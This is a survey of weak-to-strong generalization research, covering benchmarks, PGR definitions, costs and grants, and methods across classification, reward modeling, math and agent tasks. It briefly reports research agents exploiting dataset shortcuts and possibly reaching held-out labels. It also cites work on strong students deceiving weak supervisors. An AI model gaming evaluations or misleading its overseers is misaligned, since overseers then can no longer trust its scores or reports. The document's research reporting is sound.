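| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B | 25 yes-or-no datasets | ROC AUC |
| Goel and colleagues | 12 pairs, 1–3B and 7–9B | 15 of the original 22 datasets | Accuracy |
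| Anthropic's sandbox | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B | 3 yes-or-no test sets | Accuracy |

### Anthropic's sandbox

The last setup in the table is newer and more complete. Wen, Qiu and colleagues released it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) for experiments in which AI agents look for better training methods, but people can use it too. They chose its two models because the gap between them is substantial, the smaller one does better than chance, and each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours.

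Each of the three test sets has separate training data for the supervisor and the student. Each also has two sets of test questions, one similar to the training data and one deliberately different.

| Task | Training and similar test questions | Different test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat reply do people prefer? | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Is this math answer correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competitions, 2024 and 2025 |
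| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The second set of questions improves on the original design, which tested students on the same kind of data they had trained on. The coding task combines weak-to-strong training with a test of easy-to-hard generalization.

The sandbox also has baselines to compare new methods against, including training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, prompting the strong model without training it, and unsupervised elicitation, which uses no external labels. Another baseline uses reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four of these methods on the chat task, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

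A server holds the correct labels. Researchers or agents submit predictions and get back a PGR, which Anthropic used to score each of its agents' ideas. This makes scores comparable and, at least in principle, keeps the correct labels out of training. But according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the code's documentation, the simplest way to run the agents locally may not prevent them from accessing the labels.

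Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from the data. For instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't score well just by judging how hard the problem was. But their agents found other shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent answer to a math problem, which was often right. The researchers therefore used only the chat task to develop methods and kept the math and coding tasks for checking whether a method carried over. A high PGR on either of those two tasks is convincing only if these shortcuts have been ruled out.

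### What the shared defaults leave out

Nearly all of the tasks in the table are yes-or-no questions. These are easy to grade and suit some real oversight tasks, such as deciding whether code is safe to run. Results on them provide little evidence about whether a weak supervisor can train a model to write a good proof or research plan. They also favor methods like the confidence loss, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

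Balanced classes also help the confidence loss, because its cutoff is set as if half of the answers were "yes". The same is true of EleutherAI's version, which used the median of the latest 32 predictions as the cutoff. Real overseers would often be looking for something rare, such as one dangerous program in a thousand. Burns and colleagues got negative results with some related confidence losses when one answer was much more common than the other.

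The language datasets are also old. The sources that Burns and colleagues list for their 22 datasets date from 2020 or earlier, apart from some later preprocessing, so models trained since then may have learned the questions and answers from the internet. Anthropic's sandbox uses more recent material, but newer models will eventually have the same problem with it.

The largest gap in these reproductions is that they used only small models. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the experiment with GPT-4 as the student, and the groups above used students with at most 14 billion parameters. The confidence loss's best results with GPT-4 could be right, but more papers with 7-billion-parameter students wouldn't confirm them.

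### When two PGR values can't be compared

When every group uses the same default, the findings apply more narrowly but remain comparable. Results become hard to compare when the defaults differ, and the PGR formula obscures many of these differences because it expresses every result as a fraction of a gap.

One of them is the underlying score. Suppose a supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 45% for every true statement and 40% for every false one. It ranks the statements perfectly, so its ROC AUC is 1, but with the usual cutoff of 50% it answers "no" to everything and gets every true statement wrong. A student that learned only to lower the cutoff would be much more accurate, but its ROC AUC would not improve. A PGR from EleutherAI's code therefore can't be compared directly with one from OpenAI's, even for the same models and dataset.

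*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) departs further by computing PGR from excess risk, a measure of prediction error. It also adds a second ratio, which compares the student with a strong model trained on the limited supply of correct labels. If the student does worse than that model, there is no practical reason to use the weak supervisor.

PGR also depends on the choice of ceiling. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor averaged 79.2%, the student 82.5%, and the usual ceiling, a strong model trained on correct labels, 86.3%. This gives a PGR of 0.46. But they argue that this ceiling is too low, because the supervisor correctly answers some questions that the strong model gets wrong. Counting every question that either model gets right raises the ceiling to 89.2% and lowers the same student's PGR to 0.33.

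When the test data differ from the training data, researchers must also choose which dataset to train the ceiling model on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, reports results for both choices in percentage points. On unfamiliar data, naive students scored 6.37 points below a model trained on correct labels from the new dataset, but only 1.15 points below one trained on correct labels from the old dataset. More than four fifths of the 6.37-point shortfall therefore came from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels. Reporting points also avoids dividing by a tiny gap. The study's best method exceeded its ceiling on familiar data by 0.11 points, which is easier to interpret than a PGR just above 1.

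Groups also treat awkward cases differently. The plotting code in Burns and colleagues' release drops every pair in which the supervisor matches or beats the ceiling, and takes the median of the rest. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, defines PGR so that negative values count as zero. If a method has a PGR of 0.5 on one dataset and −0.5 on another, its average is 0 under the original formula but 0.25 under the textbook's, which leaves out the harm the method did on the second dataset.

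Papers that agree on all of this can still differ in their model pairs, stopping rules and random seeds, and in the vision results the same team's PGR can shift by 16 points. Small differences between papers therefore mean very little unless one group has rerun the other's method in its own setup. Goel and colleagues urge researchers to release their models' predictions on individual questions, so that others can recompute PGR under whichever definition they prefer.

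## Low cost, grants and the many papers proposing better methods

Shared code makes a weak-to-strong experiment easy to start, and the design keeps costs low. It works with any two models of unequal ability and any dataset with known answers, needs no participants, and gives researchers a single number, PGR, to improve. When Burns previewed the results in December 2023, he recommended the problem to academics, saying that it needed little computing power and was closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment direction he knew of, so newcomers could contribute immediately.

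### What one run costs

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. Take a student with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 yes-or-no questions of 100 tokens each, or a million tokens in all. One pass through them takes:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ operations

A data-center GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about seven minutes. Longer texts, repeated passes and model loading add time. A more cautious estimate uses Anthropic's sandbox, where each fine-tuning run takes up to two hours. Assuming each run occupies one GPU that rents for $3 an hour, training a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model costs at most $18.

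A paper needs many such runs. A group comparing one new method with plain training on five datasets, with three random seeds, would train 60 models at a total cost of about $360. Failed attempts and tuning could easily raise that to $3,600, which is still far below the roughly $89,000 in basic pay for the larger of Recchia and colleagues' human studies.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

In the same talk, Burns announced $7 million in grants for superalignment, OpenAI's name for the problem of aligning superhuman AI. He also promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants program.

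In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI announced a $10 million grant program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. At least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organization, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. That $75,000 would buy 25,000 GPU-hours at $3 an hour.

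The stated topics were weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), scalable oversight, and others, including honesty and adversarial robustness. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI asked recipients for a brief email each quarter and required them to make their results public.

Some recipients appear in university news and paper acknowledgments. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports a $133,000 grant to Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist studying when weak human supervision can improve strong models. The announcement doesn't name the grant program, but Ho's subject fits it. The program also funded work outside weak-to-strong research. One contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant.

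OpenAI's grants probably don't explain most of the papers that propose better methods. Liu and Alahi (2024) credit the Swiss National Science Foundation for funding *Co-Supervised Learning*, which appeared only two months after the original paper. Chinese public funds supported *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which studies whether strong students deceive weak supervisors. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists American defense and science agencies and several companies as funders, but not OpenAI. Low cost and public code may have mattered more than the grants.

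OpenAI dissolved the team behind the program, Superalignment, in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026). OpenAI disbanded the successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026.

OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. In April 2026 it announced a separate pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, whose listed priorities include robustness and the oversight of AI agents but not weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI also funds outside alignment research through the Alignment Project of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which lists £5.6 million from OpenAI in the £27 million available.

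### Several supervisors instead of one

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two large families of method papers, those that combine several weak supervisors and those that refine the training in repeated rounds. Other papers select among the weak labels or change the training loss.

Liu and Alahi replace a single weak image classifier with specialists, each covering some of the categories. In outline, their method works as follows:

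1. A generalist supervisor labels the images, and the student trains on those labels.
2. The student predicts a category for each image. The image then goes to the specialist whose own prediction comes closest to the student's.
3. That specialist's label replaces the old one, unless the two models disagree too much, in which case the image is left out.
4. The student trains on the remaining images, and the cycle repeats with more and narrower specialists.

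Suppose the student mistakes a husky for a malamute. The guess is wrong, but it is close enough that the photograph still goes to the dog specialist, which may identify the breed correctly.

Liu and Alahi found that PGR on the ImageNet photo collection was more than 15% higher with eight specialist supervisors than with one generalist. However, each specialist chose among only 125 categories, while the generalist chose among 1,000. When an oracle sent every image to the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the supervisors' accuracy by over 5 points. But picking the right specialist out of eight already rules out seven eighths of the categories. Without the oracle, their method kept about two thirds of the gain.

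Agrawal and colleagues adapt an older technique, AdaBoost, to models that write text. They train one small model on labeled questions, find the tokens it gets wrong, and give those tokens more weight when they train the next. The models then vote on each token of the answers that the student will learn from. A model's vote has the weight:

α = log((1 − ε) / ε) − log((1 − ε₀) / ε₀)

Here ε is the model's weighted error rate and ε₀ is the error rate before any fine-tuning. A model that hasn't improved gets a weight of zero. If ε₀ is 60%, a model with a 40% error rate gets a weight of 0.81 and one with a 30% error rate gets 1.25.

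The ensemble raised the student's accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on nine tests when the Qwen supervisors had 3 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. The largest gain is uncertain because the text gives it as 1.17 points, but the scores in the table differ by 3.88.

Most of the benefit seems to come from better labels, not from better generalization. On ARC's science questions, replacing a single supervisor with an ensemble raised the supervisor's score from 54.0% to 57.0% and the student's from 56.7% to 58.7%, so the student's lead fell from 2.7 points to 1.7. The lead also shrank on the other two datasets where training and test questions were alike. PGR can obscure this if it is always measured from the single supervisor's score. Measured that way, it rises from 0.51 to 0.87 on ARC, but the ensemble's student reaches only 0.71 when measured from the ensemble that supplied its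 labels.

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) got weaker results in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. They used bagging, which trains several supervisors on different random samples and combines their answers. Combining seventeen copies of the smallest GPT-2 raised the supervisors' accuracy on science questions from 66.1% to 68.9%. The smallest student gained 1.9 points, the next gained 1.2 and the largest gained none. With boosting, the students' scores changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. The test had 2,000 items, so the standard error of each score is about one point.

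They also found that the more accurate of two ensembles produced slightly worse students. The difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, but *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen. A student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Unlabeled data can't generally reveal which set is better, so choosing the weights well requires some correct labels. The proof covers linear students, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed model, but not full fine-tuning.

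### Debate to improve the labels

Sang and colleagues also explored letting stronger models help the weak supervisor before it labels anything, including through debate. For a science question with a proposed answer, such a method works roughly like this:

1. One copy of a strong model argues that the answer is right, and another argues that it is wrong.
2. The weak supervisor reads both arguments and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
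3. The student trains on that probability as its label.

The supervisor now relies on arguments from the kind of model it is supposed to supervise. If those arguments are persuasive whichever side is right, the labels could get worse. Elasky and colleagues linked successful debate to a critic better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims, and both conditions would probably matter here too. A fair test would also use open consultancy as a baseline, since the strong model's knowledge might explain the whole gain.

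### Refinement and its limits

In refinement, the strong model rewrites the labels itself. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyze a version with these steps:

1. The weak supervisor answers a set of questions.
2. Researchers put several of these questions and answers in the strong model's prompt, followed by another question.
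3. The strong model writes its own answer, with the examples as a guide to what is wanted.
4. The strong model trains on the new answers. An iterative version then repeats the process with the improved model.

Somerstep had helped introduce refinement in 2024, and the later paper asks whether anything could do better. It treats the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, one of which is the desired one. The weak examples help the model infer which concept to use, but they rarely settle the matter completely. In symbols, the probability of a refined answer y to a question x is:

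q(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) · w(k | x)

The first factor is the probability of that answer under concept k, and w is the weight the model gives the concept after seeing the examples. If the examples raise the weight of the desired persona from 50% to 90%, one refined answer in ten still comes from the wrong persona, and generating more answers in the same way doesn't change that share. Plain training on weak labels leaves a different lasting error, because the student also learns the supervisor's faults.

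Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a third procedure would reach the right answer with enough data. It separates the concepts in the strong model's output, finds the one the weak supervisor is demonstrating, and uses the strong model's own version of that concept.

The researchers tried all three approaches on a toy task, teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from examples written by smaller models. Plain training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, while the third procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The task suited the third procedure because the researchers assumed a mixture of one desirable and one undesirable persona. They acknowledge that this procedure may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. On grade-school math, refinement did better than plain training but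 worse than training on high-quality solutions.

The theorem shows that refinement leaves some error, but that error could be small. Until someone finds a practical replacement, refinement may still be the better choice.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Data selection methods try to keep the weak labels that are likely to help. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. If the classifier predicts that it can, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, smoothed using the labels of related questions. The method therefore depends on the classifier detecting the strong model's confident errors.

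*Trust Functions* (2026) examines the weak supervisor instead. It trains the student only on the labels predicted to be correct, based on the supervisor's internal activations. Across several domains, students often matched models trained on correct labels and sometimes beat them. Each student could also become the next supervisor, with further gains at each step.

The filter tended to select easier examples, so part of its success may be due to easy-to-hard generalization. *Trust Functions* also found benefits beyond removing wrong labels, such as more consistent training signals. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, instead suggest selecting examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. The weak model can label such examples correctly, and the strong model can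 learn the harder pattern from them.

### Which methods face each other

The table covers eight papers, including two on the confidence loss.

| Paper | What it changes | Supervisor and student | Tasks | Main comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Loss | GPT-2-level model and GPT-4 | 22 yes-or-no datasets | Plain training | Median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% |
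| EleutherAI | Loss | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B | 21 yes-or-no datasets | Plain training | ROC AUC better on 16 datasets, not significant overall |
| Liu and Alahi | Several supervisors | AlexNet and DINOv2 | Two image collections | Plain training, one supervisor | PGR up by about 14% to 17% |
| Sang and colleagues | Several supervisors (bagging) | GPT-2 models | SciQ | Plain training, one supervisor | Accuracy up by 0 to 1.9 points |
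| Agrawal and colleagues | Several supervisors (boosting) | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | ARC, Quartz, Math-mc, MMLU | Plain training, one supervisor | Accuracy up by 1.0 to 3.9 points |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Data selection | Qwen 1.8B and 14B | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | Confidence loss and other baselines | Better accuracy and PGR |
| *Trust Functions* | Data selection | Chain in which each student supervises the next | Several domains | Training on correct labels | Often equal, sometimes better |
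| Somerstep and colleagues | Identifying the desired concept | Models of 2B to 8B and GPT-4o-mini | Learning a persona | Plain training and refinement | Persona learned without losing accuracy |

In five of the eight studies, the main comparison is only with plain training. That was reasonable for Burns and colleagues, who had no earlier methods to beat, and for EleutherAI, which was checking their methods. Only *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and Somerstep and colleagues test a new method against an earlier improvement on plain training. *Trust Functions* compares its main result with training on correct labels, which shows how close its method comes to the ceiling but not whether it beats other methods. Agrawal and colleagues discuss both earlier papers on multiple supervisors but don't include either paper's method in their main results.

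A fixed setup would let readers rank the methods directly, but it would also limit research to a narrow set of tasks and tempt researchers to chase small gains on them. Much of that downside already exists, since most of these papers use questions with known answers and measure success in similar ways. Readers still can't rank the methods directly, because no two rows of the table share both their models and their tasks.

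Small gains also become less convincing as more groups look for them. Suppose ten groups each test a useless method, and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. On average, the best of the ten will appear to beat plain training by about 1.5 points, which is as large as many of the gains in the table. A gain of that size needs to be repeated on new datasets before anyone builds on it.

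Computing costs are a poor reason to leave out other groups' methods, since testing five of them on five datasets with three seeds would cost about $450 on the assumptions above. The researchers' time is the larger expense, because each method has to be adapted and tuned before the comparison is fair. Anthropic's best hand-tuned baseline, which reached a PGR of 0.23, took a week of such work. Researchers proposing a new method have little incentive to spend that long tuning the methods it competes with.

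## The weak-to-strong design in vision, reward modeling, harmlessness and agent tasks

Researchers have also tried the weak-to-strong design outside the question-answering tasks that most method papers use. Image classification fits the design easily because each photograph has one correct category. Step-by-step math problems and online shopping tasks can have many right outputs, so researchers had to change what the supervisor provides.

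### Image classifiers

Burns and colleagues included an image test in their 2023 study because GPT-4 had probably seen people answer questions like those in the language tasks, and abilities that a model learns without such examples could be harder to elicit.

Burns and colleagues therefore chose DINO models, which learn from images without labels, as students. AlexNet, the supervisor, sorted 40,000 photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. They trained a linear classifier to predict AlexNet's labels from a DINO model's internal representations, without changing the DINO model. The ceiling was the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels.

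On new photographs, AlexNet scored 56.6%, the smaller student 60.7% and the student's ceiling 63.7%, which gives a PGR of 58%. The larger student was more accurate, but its PGR was about 42% because its ceiling was also much higher.

A student can thus outperform its supervisor without having seen people do the task. But these students were linear classifiers on fixed representations, which can't reproduce every pattern in AlexNet's mistakes. That limit may have kept them from copying the mistakes, and fine-tuning the whole model could give a different result.

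Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader set of image tests in *Vision Superalignment*. They report that students beat the same models trained on full sets of correct labels, but the students in those tests had the correct labels too. On ImageNet, for example, a vision model scored 83.53% when trained on correct labels alone and 83.86% when it also learned from a weaker model's predictions. Adding a weak model's predictions to correct labels apparently helps a little, but that is no use to a supervisor who doesn't have correct labels.

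In their seven tests with weak labels alone, every student stayed below its ceiling. The table shows three of these tests, with PGR calculated from the reported accuracies. AdaptConf is their new training loss.

| Images | Supervisor and student | Supervisor, % | Student, plain training, % | Student, AdaptConf, % | Ceiling, % | PGR with AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 and WRN-40-2 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 0.89 |
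| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 80.4 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 0.68 |

These PGRs are high, but the setup may inflate them. It comes from knowledge distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another and both usually train on the same images. If they did so here, the supervisor was labeling images it had already trained on, so the weak labels were more accurate than its predictions on the test set.

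The CIFAR-100 students also seem to have started without pretraining, so they had no earlier knowledge to elicit, and their gains must have come from something else, such as a better network design. Yao and colleagues note theoretical work in which the effect arises without pretraining, but in their own language model tests it emerged only as pretraining progressed. The ImageNet student was pretrained on unlabeled images, so its result is the closest to the DINO test.

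AdaptConf builds on OpenAI's confidence loss, which gives a fixed weight to the student's own answer. Guo and colleagues wanted that weight to depend on the student's confidence in each image. They also took the student's top category as its answer, so their version doesn't need a cutoff between yes and no and can handle 1,000 categories. Leaving aside an optional temperature setting, the published formula for the weight simplifies to:

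β = p_w / (p_s + p_w)

Here p_s is the student's probability for its own top category, and p_w is its probability for the supervisor's category. Suppose the student assigns a photograph a 90% probability of showing a fox and 5% of showing a wolf, and the supervisor labels it a wolf. The formula gives the student's answer a weight of 5%, although the method is meant to give a confident student more weight. With p_s in the numerator, the weight would be 95%, which is presumably what Guo and colleagues intended.

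In the tests with weak labels alone, AdaptConf always beat OpenAI's confidence loss, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

### Reward models

OpenAI's weakest results in 2023 were on reward modeling, where students usually recovered about a tenth of the performance gap. Studies on public data have since reported much higher recovery, but the problem is still far from solved.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses six datasets of human preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervises one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervises another with 8 billion. For each pair of replies, the supervisor estimates the probability that people would prefer reply A to reply B. The student gives each reply a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to match that probability:

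P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The ceiling is the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on the human preferences.

The two model pairs were each trained on all six datasets, giving twelve cases. On new examples from the same dataset, plainly trained students beat their supervisor in nine cases, by up to 4.9 points, and fell below it in three. The median PGR was about 86%. But the gap between supervisor and ceiling was never much more than 5 points, and in four cases it was less than one. In one of those four, a gain of 0.82 points produced a PGR of about 1,000%.

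The students also had a head start. Burns and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained, whereas the Llama student had already been trained as an assistant and had probably learned a good deal about what people prefer. These results therefore don't explain why OpenAI's students did badly or show that they would do better now.

The confidence loss did no better than it had in OpenAI's experiments. It beat plain training in six of the twelve cases.

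### Transfer to other preference data

The more original part of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests each reward model on datasets it did not train on. The paper calls this transfer fragile, and accuracy can drop substantially on unfamiliar data. But its figures are somewhat more encouraging, since plainly trained students beat their supervisor in 22 of 24 such tests, though often by only a point or two.

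The researchers suspected that training on weak labels damages general knowledge from pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, works as follows:

1. They keep a frozen copy of the student from before weak-to-strong training.
2. The student and the copy process the same replies.
3. The training loss penalizes the student for differences between its internal representations of the replies and the copy's.

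With ANCHOR, the student never performed worse than its supervisor on familiar data and beat it in 23 of the 24 transfer tests. Training took about 14% longer.

Simpler ways of limiting the change to the student also helped in the one case where the researchers compared them. On familiar data, the student beat its supervisor by 1.7 points with plain training, 2.5 with early stopping, 2.7 with a penalty for moving its parameters away from their pretrained values, and 3.6 with ANCHOR. Burns and colleagues had seen no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, but weight decay pulls parameters toward zero rather than their pretrained values.

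### Training an assistant on weak judgments

Burns and colleagues left open whether a weakly trained reward model would hold up when developers use it to train an assistant. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective for such training, which in outline is to maximize:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Training will push the assistant toward any replies that the reward model overrates. A reward model that ranks 70% of ordinary pairs correctly could do much worse on replies selected for their high scores. The distance penalty limits the damage by keeping the assistant close to its earlier behavior, but it also limits what the assistant can learn.

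There is little evidence on this step. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports a small test in which the reward model picked the best of four replies, and ANCHOR improved its choices on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Picking from four replies puts far less optimization pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning, which the researchers left to future work.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a weak reward model to compare two replies, labeling the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The strong model is then aligned directly on these pairs. The student here is the model that writes replies, so no stronger reward model corrects the weak one's labels before they are used in training.

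*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) similarly uses small models to guide larger ones. Larger guides worked better. For a student with 6.9 billion parameters, a guide with 1.4 billion outperformed one with 70 million by about 9%.

The same paper includes a cautionary result on over-optimization. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant on an early preference dataset with fairly poor replies. One baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. With full training, DPO and a related method made the assistant steadily worse. The preferences came from people, so the weakness was in the replies, not in a weak model's labels. Still, an assistant that is already better than both replies in a pair may learn little from being told which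 is less bad.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can acquire its supervisor's fairness, robustness or privacy, in addition to accuracy. Their main experiments used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million.

They measured four properties:

- For fairness, the models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The measure was the difference between how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women.
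- For robustness to style, the models judged the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- For adversarial robustness, they answered language questions that someone had altered to cause mistakes.
- For privacy, the models trained on emails from the company Enron. The researchers gave a model the beginning of an email and measured how much of the original text it reproduced.

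PGR didn't suit all of these, so the researchers instead counted a property as generalizing if the student did better than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling. The ceiling was a strong model trained on correct labels, with the amount of extra training for the property chosen to best balance that property against accuracy.

They tried giving extra training for the property to neither model, to only the supervisor, and to both. When the property was fairness, this training penalized predictions that varied with a person's sex.

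| Property | Neither model | Supervisor only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Both kinds of robustness generalized even without extra training. The researchers measured robustness as accuracy on altered text, so this result may simply reflect a larger model's better understanding of such text. When extra training raised the supervisor's adversarial robustness from 71% to 78%, a student without that training could no longer surpass it.

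For fairness, by contrast, training only the supervisor made the student fairer than before, but no fairer than the supervisor. The student surpassed its supervisor only when it was itself trained for fairness. Gains in fairness and adversarial robustness reached 3 percentage points, which for fairness meant a 60% reduction in the gap between men and women. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5%.

The successes in the last column may come mostly from the student's own extra training rather than from the weak labels. A fourth arrangement, in which only the student gets the extra training, would help separate the two causes. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that the result for adversarial robustness disappeared with a 70-million-parameter supervisor, even when both models had extra training.

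Privacy did not generalize from the supervisor to the student. Privacy training reduced the share of text the supervisor reproduced from 18% to 14%, but the student's share fell only from 45% to 44%. Training the student for privacy as well lowered its share to 26%, still well above the supervisor's. The supervisor's protection covered only its own training data, and the student had trained on different emails. Larger models also tend to memorize more. Even the ceiling did no better than the supervisor, so there was no gap for the student to recover.

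### Harmless and helpful answers

The reward model results don't suggest that harmlessness is harder to pass on than helpfulness. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, students trained without special methods beat their supervisor on familiar data in five of six harmlessness tests and four of six helpfulness tests. But these models only judge replies, and a model that recognizes a harmful reply might still write one.

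In 2025 Yougang Lyu and colleagues applied the design to models that write their own answers. In their method, MACPO (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization), weak supervisors and a strong student learn from one another's better answers and learn to avoid worse ones over several rounds. Yao and colleagues class it with methods that refine training in repeated rounds.

The main difference from the original design is that the supervisors also improve. Comparing the student only with the original supervisor would count progress that the weak models also made as the student's alone, as it would with an ensemble of supervisors.

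None of these tests is designed to catch a student that misleads its supervisor, the risk that *Super(ficial)-alignment* examines.

### Why one label is not enough for longer tasks

A yes-or-no question needs only one label, which can be wrong in only one way. A worked solution or a shopping task has many steps, and a single label for all of them doesn't show which step caused a failure.

A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time will complete only 36% of its attempts without a mistake, yet its failed attempts will contain fewer than two mistakes on average. A student that learns to avoid everything in a failed attempt will therefore also avoid about 18 good steps, while imitating the attempt would teach it the mistakes.

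The confidence loss does not help with open-ended answers, so researchers have given the student whole worked examples, or pairs of better and worse ones.

### Mathematical reasoning

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, three small models (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B) each supervise Llama 2 70B on math problems. They write complete solutions, and Llama 2 70B is trained on them. The ceiling is the performance of Llama 2 70B when it is trained on correct solutions instead.

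Plain training worked badly. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, the student scored 29%, compared with Gemma's 25%. On competition problems from MATH, the student scored 10.0%, below Gemma's 11.6%.

The student scored far higher, 56%, when the researchers put four of Gemma's GSM8K solutions in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar solutions had apparently taught it to solve problems as badly as Gemma did. Burns and colleagues had found that prompting with weak labels could match or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest models, but here prompting scored 27 points higher.

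The researchers then developed a method in two stages:

1. The weak model and the prompted strong model each solve every problem. The researchers keep the problems on which the two final answers agree and fine-tune the strong model on those solutions.
2. The improved strong model solves each problem several times. If one answer comes up often enough, for instance in 6 of 10 attempts, the researchers treat it as correct. They pair a solution that reaches it with one that doesn't, always including the weak model's solution in the pair, and train the strong model to prefer the better one.

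In one problem, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15, while the strong model's solutions gave 25. Training paired the weak solution, as the worse example, with a better one, so the strong model could learn from the mistake without imitating it.

With Gemma as the supervisor, the method reached 64.5% on GSM8K, 35 points above plain training but only 8 above the prompt with four weak solutions, which is the fairer comparison. After the first stage the model had scored 56.0%, about the same as with the prompt, so the whole 8-point advantage came from the second stage.

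The weak model's solutions mattered in that second stage. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, preference training raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%. When the strong model supplied both solutions in each pair, accuracy was 62.4%.

Gains were smaller on harder problems. On MATH, one form of preference training raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points (5 to 11 of the 500 test problems), while DPO lowered it with all three supervisors. On the two hardest levels, the best students surpassed the ceiling model, which had been trained only on correct solutions and not to distinguish them from incorrect ones.

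The researchers also tried Llama 3 70B, but prompting alone brought out most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH. So they moved to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant as supervisor. The supervisor solved 37 of 313 test problems, a plainly trained student solved 39, and a student trained with the two-stage method solved 49. The gain of ten problems over plain training is promising, but the test is small.

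### Agents

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the weak-to-strong design on agents, which see the result of each action before choosing the next. It used three simulated environments: WebShop (an online store), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and AlfWorld (household tasks).

In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B supervised Llama 2 13B. The researchers trained the weak model on expert demonstrations, then had it attempt each task several times. The labels were its complete sequences of actions, both successful and failed, along with the environment's score for each attempt.

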